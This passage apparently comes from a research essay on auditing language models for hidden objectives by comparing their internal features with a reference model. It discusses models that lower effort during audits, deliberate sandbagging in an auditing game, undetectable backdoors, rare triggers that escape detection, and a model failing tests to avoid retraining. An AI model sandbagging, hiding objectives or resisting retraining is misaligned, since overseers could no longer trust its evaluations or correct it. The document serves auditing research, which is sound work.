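Suppose a layer in both models has the same two features. One has strength 1 during an audit and 0 otherwise, and the other has strength 1 when the model can answer correctly. The reference model's later layers ignore the audit feature. The new model's later layers subtract 0.8 times the audit feature's strength from the effort that goes into the answer.

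| Situation | Activation in both models | Effort, reference | Effort, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Same question in an audit | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

At this layer, every similarity score is perfect and both features have a perfect match. A stitch has no penalty in either direction, because it gives the receiver's later layers exactly the activations they would have had anyway.

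Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this separation of representation and function in two-layer linear networks, which map an input x to a representation W₁x and then to an output W₂W₁x. Changing only W₂ changes the output and leaves every representation as it was. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the representations without affecting the output. For one task, Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the items' representations form the outline of an elephant.

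They also show that networks that must keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less of this freedom. The task then determines which inputs the network represents as similar. If real models are like this, two models that do the same job should have similar representations, which would mean fewer false alarms. This would not help with the case in the table, where the representations match but the jobs differ.

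*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that if two representations are similar in the strong sense of preserving the same information about the whole input, any task that depends only on the input is equally possible from either. A match is therefore evidence of what information is available to the rest of a model, but it gives little evidence of which information the model uses.

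### Comparing how models use their concepts

The simplest remedy is to compare when features are active instead of whether they exist. In the example, low effort during an audit would appear as an activation in a later layer. An auditor could run both models on the same questions, with and without signs of an audit, and look for features whose activity changes in only one model.

The auditor can go further with a causal test. If the auditor suppresses the audit feature in each model, the reference's effort on the audit question stays at 1, while the new model's rises from 0.2 to 1. The test can use an independently trained reference because each intervention is made within one model. The auditor would also need to know how much such effects vary between trusted models, since Ognev and colleagues found only modest overlap in the words that a shared feature promotes.

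To find out which features to test, a researcher can trace the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the chain of features that leads to it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for a model trained to reason at length before answering. At each layer, they kept the base model's feedforward block and trained a small sparse network T to supply the difference:

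base block(x) + T(x) ≈ reasoning model's block(x)

Every feature of T therefore stands for a change in computation. Hu and colleagues warn that the new computation may still use representations the base model already had. Only 8.6% of the features they classified were directly about reasoning, while about 48% looked like ordinary language features and 37% concerned technical subjects.

They then traced the model's habit of writing words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. An auditor would want this kind of evidence about a hidden objective, because it links particular features to a behaviour and tests the link. But the method requires the model's own base model, and it leaves out changes in the attention layers, which move information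 between tokens.

Changes in connections matter in other cases of fine-tuning too. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers and hardly changed the early layers.

There is no settled definition of a shared circuit for unrelated models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes one and estimates the distance between circuits from the similarity of the models' representations. It assumes that a small change in a circuit causes a proportionally small change in the representations. A hidden objective might depend on a small change like this, which would then be easy to overlook. Until there is a better method, an auditor could separately trace how each model makes one important decision, such as whether to report a security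 flaw, and compare the results by hand.

### What a reference can be trusted for

A more capable model should have concepts that an older reference model lacks. It may have learned about recent events, or understand a branch of mathematics that the reference model never mastered. A new concept alone is therefore no cause for alarm, and the more capable the new model is, the more harmless new concepts the auditor will find.

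Conversely, the reference may share the flaw. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Most developers train on large amounts of web text, so an independently trained reference probably has similar features. But training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, so a reference can have the concepts without the behaviour.

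A reference model can also be biased. If Llama is the reference for Qwen, American exceptionalism will show up as a concept missing from Qwen rather than as a bias in Llama.

A long record of good behaviour shows how the reference model acted in the situations that came up. It doesn't show that the model lacks a concept, or that it would act well in an unusual situation. Some auditors instead trust a reference model because it is too weak to carry out a complicated plan. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) shows the difficulty with this choice. In the game, a team of auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The auditors could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they knew to be harmless.

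One of the five was a copy of that same small model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected a larger model to be more capable, and when it wasn't, they put the chance that it was underperforming at 95%. The rules rewarded confident answers, so 95% may overstate their confidence, but in the first phase they judged only one of the five models correctly. They also tried to find hidden ability by changing the prompt. Different harmless models improved with different prompts, which made calibration against the reference "ineffective and misleading".

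These were mostly comparisons of behaviour, but in comparisons of internals, too, one harmless model is not enough to establish what is normal for harmless models. An auditor should also choose a reference model that suits the question. For flattery, a good reference is a model that testers have found not to flatter, and for political slant, a model from a developer under different political pressures.

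Using several references helps, but the result depends on how the auditor combines them. Suppose each of four references has a 30% chance of sharing the flaw, independently of the others. If the auditor flags only features that all four lack, the chance of flagging the flaw is 0.7⁴, or 24%, compared with 70% for a single reference. Flagging features that at least one reference lacks raises the chance to 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%, but it also lengthens the list by adding features that just one reference happens to lack. A sensible compromise is to keep every feature and record how many references have it.

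Independence is also doubtful. If the flaw comes from text that all the developers used, either all four references have it or none do. The probability is then 70% under both rules, and adding references does not change it.

### Whether the texts bring the feature out

Suppose that a trigger for hidden behaviour occurs on average once in a billion tokens of ordinary text. A comparison on 100 million tokens, the amount that Jiralerspong and Bricken used, would contain 0.1 occurrences on average. The chance of at least one is

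1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A 95% chance would take 3 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues collected the examples they used to interpret their features from about 37 million tokens, where the chance would be less than 4%.

A single occurrence would hardly be enough, because a dictionary learns a feature from repeated examples. If it needed 100 of them, the auditor would have to process about 100 billion tokens. If someone chose a meaningless string that nobody else writes as the trigger, ordinary text would never contain it.

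A hidden objective doesn't have to be so rare, because it could be active in many conversations. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature raised so consistently that they could separate misaligned from aligned models with a single prompt, although they had chosen their prompts to bring out misbehaviour. An auditor can improve the odds of detecting a hidden aim by using the new model's own answers in situations where the aim would matter, such as tests, requests for access to other systems and conversations about its future training.

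### Why most flags are false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a comparison yields 5,000 exclusive features, only one of which matters, and a filter, such as a language model reading descriptions, flags 90% of the features that matter and 2% of the rest. On average, it flags 0.9 features that matter and about 100 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 112 is correct.

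| Filter | Features that matter and pass | Harmless features that pass | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% and 2% | 0.90 | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| Passes 90% and 0.2% | 0.90 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| Two independent filters, each passing 90% and 2% | 0.81 | 2 | 1 in 3.5 |

Following up about 100 flags is feasible. A second filter, such as steering, would greatly shorten the work but raise the chance of losing the real feature from 10% to 19%. The last row assumes that the filters' errors are independent, which may not hold if the same language model judges both the descriptions and the steered answers.

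The calculation also assumes that the new model has a feature that matters. If only one model in ten has one, about 1 flag in 1,100 is real. A model with no hidden objective would still produce about 100 flags, so the length of the list is not evidence that something is wrong.

In studies of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues kept 10 of their 1,000 candidates (1%) after steering, while Vetter and colleagues read the descriptions first and chose about 30 candidates per model. Of those chosen candidates, 20% caused misalignment when turned up. Random features from the same pool almost never did, so reading the descriptions was useful. Both teams had an advantage over an auditor because they already knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and could measure it after every intervention.

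### Recognising the feature

Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activity had changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most. Most of the 200 largest increases and decreases were in features for things like conversation structure or particular tokens. An auditor who read only the top of the list could easily miss the cause of the behaviour.

A suggestive feature description can also mislead. After their game, Taylor and colleagues applied an existing dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to the two underperforming models, which were fine-tuned versions of Llama. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active. But on the same tests, the original model's most active feature was described as representing the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, even though that model had not refused anything.

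Auditors may also discount good evidence. During the game, deception probes gave high readings for one of the two underperforming models on many tests, including when compared with the reference. But the auditors had also seen false alarms from these probes, so they didn't trust the readings enough to change their verdict. The AI agents that Sheshadri and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

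### A limit in principle

Better tools could make each of these steps more likely to succeed, but some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical tool. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under two assumptions, no efficient detector can tell certain backdoored image classifiers from a clean reference, even with full access to the weights. The assumptions are that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is as hard as researchers believe, and that the original classifier makes its decisions by a sufficient margin.

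Sparse PCA detection means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The belief that it is hard rests largely on another problem, planted clique, which involves finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for the hard cases of planted clique.

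A comparison of features is an efficient algorithm, so the result would apply to it. But the proof concerns backdoors that someone deliberately builds into an image classifier. It doesn't imply that an objective arising by accident in a language model is equally well hidden.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on removing backdoors without first finding them. Taylor and colleagues had some success applying the same approach to underperformance. Training on one correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it less useful for telling the two kinds apart.

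### What a matched feature is about

There is also a philosophical objection to the whole approach. Similarity scores, stitches and feature matching all depend on activations varying together, and a correlation doesn't settle what a feature is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* bases this objection on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs whenever the animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation would be the same whether the state represented dogs and was occasionally mistaken, or correctly represented "dog, or horse in poor light".

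An auditor may find two features that fire on the same test questions but represent different concepts. One might represent being under test and the other multiple-choice questions.

The best reply is that the content of a state depends on its function as well as its causes. On this view, the brain state represents dogs because its function is to help the animal respond to dogs, and it is in error when a horse sets it off. Some versions of the theory tie function to evolution, which would exclude AI models. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning to establish a function too, as long as the state reliably contributes to success. The key factor is then how later parts of the system use the state, which researchers can study by experiment.

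Chalmers thinks neither information nor use is enough on its own. Information works well for perception, and use works better for abstract concepts such as democracy, although use often leaves several interpretations open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the work of Jacqueline Harding, who has turned such ideas into criteria that researchers can test. According to Chalmers, these criteria cover information, use and the possibility of error.

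An auditor could apply all three checks to a feature that seems to represent being under test. The feature should fire during tests of many formats but not during an ordinary user's multiple-choice quiz. Suppressing it should make the model behave as it does outside tests. When it fires by mistake, the model should behave as if it were under test. Passing these checks in both models would be much better evidence of a shared concept than a high correlation.

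Even then, the auditor would know that the model represents being under test, but not what it aims at. According to a classic principle that Chalmers describes, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. An auditor can apply this principle by changing what the model has reason to believe and checking which outcome its actions still favour. For example, a model might fail a test when told that a high score will lead to retraining, and pass it when told that a low score will. That would suggest that the model aims to avoid retraining. Giving the reference the same two instructions would show whether the pattern is specific to the new model.
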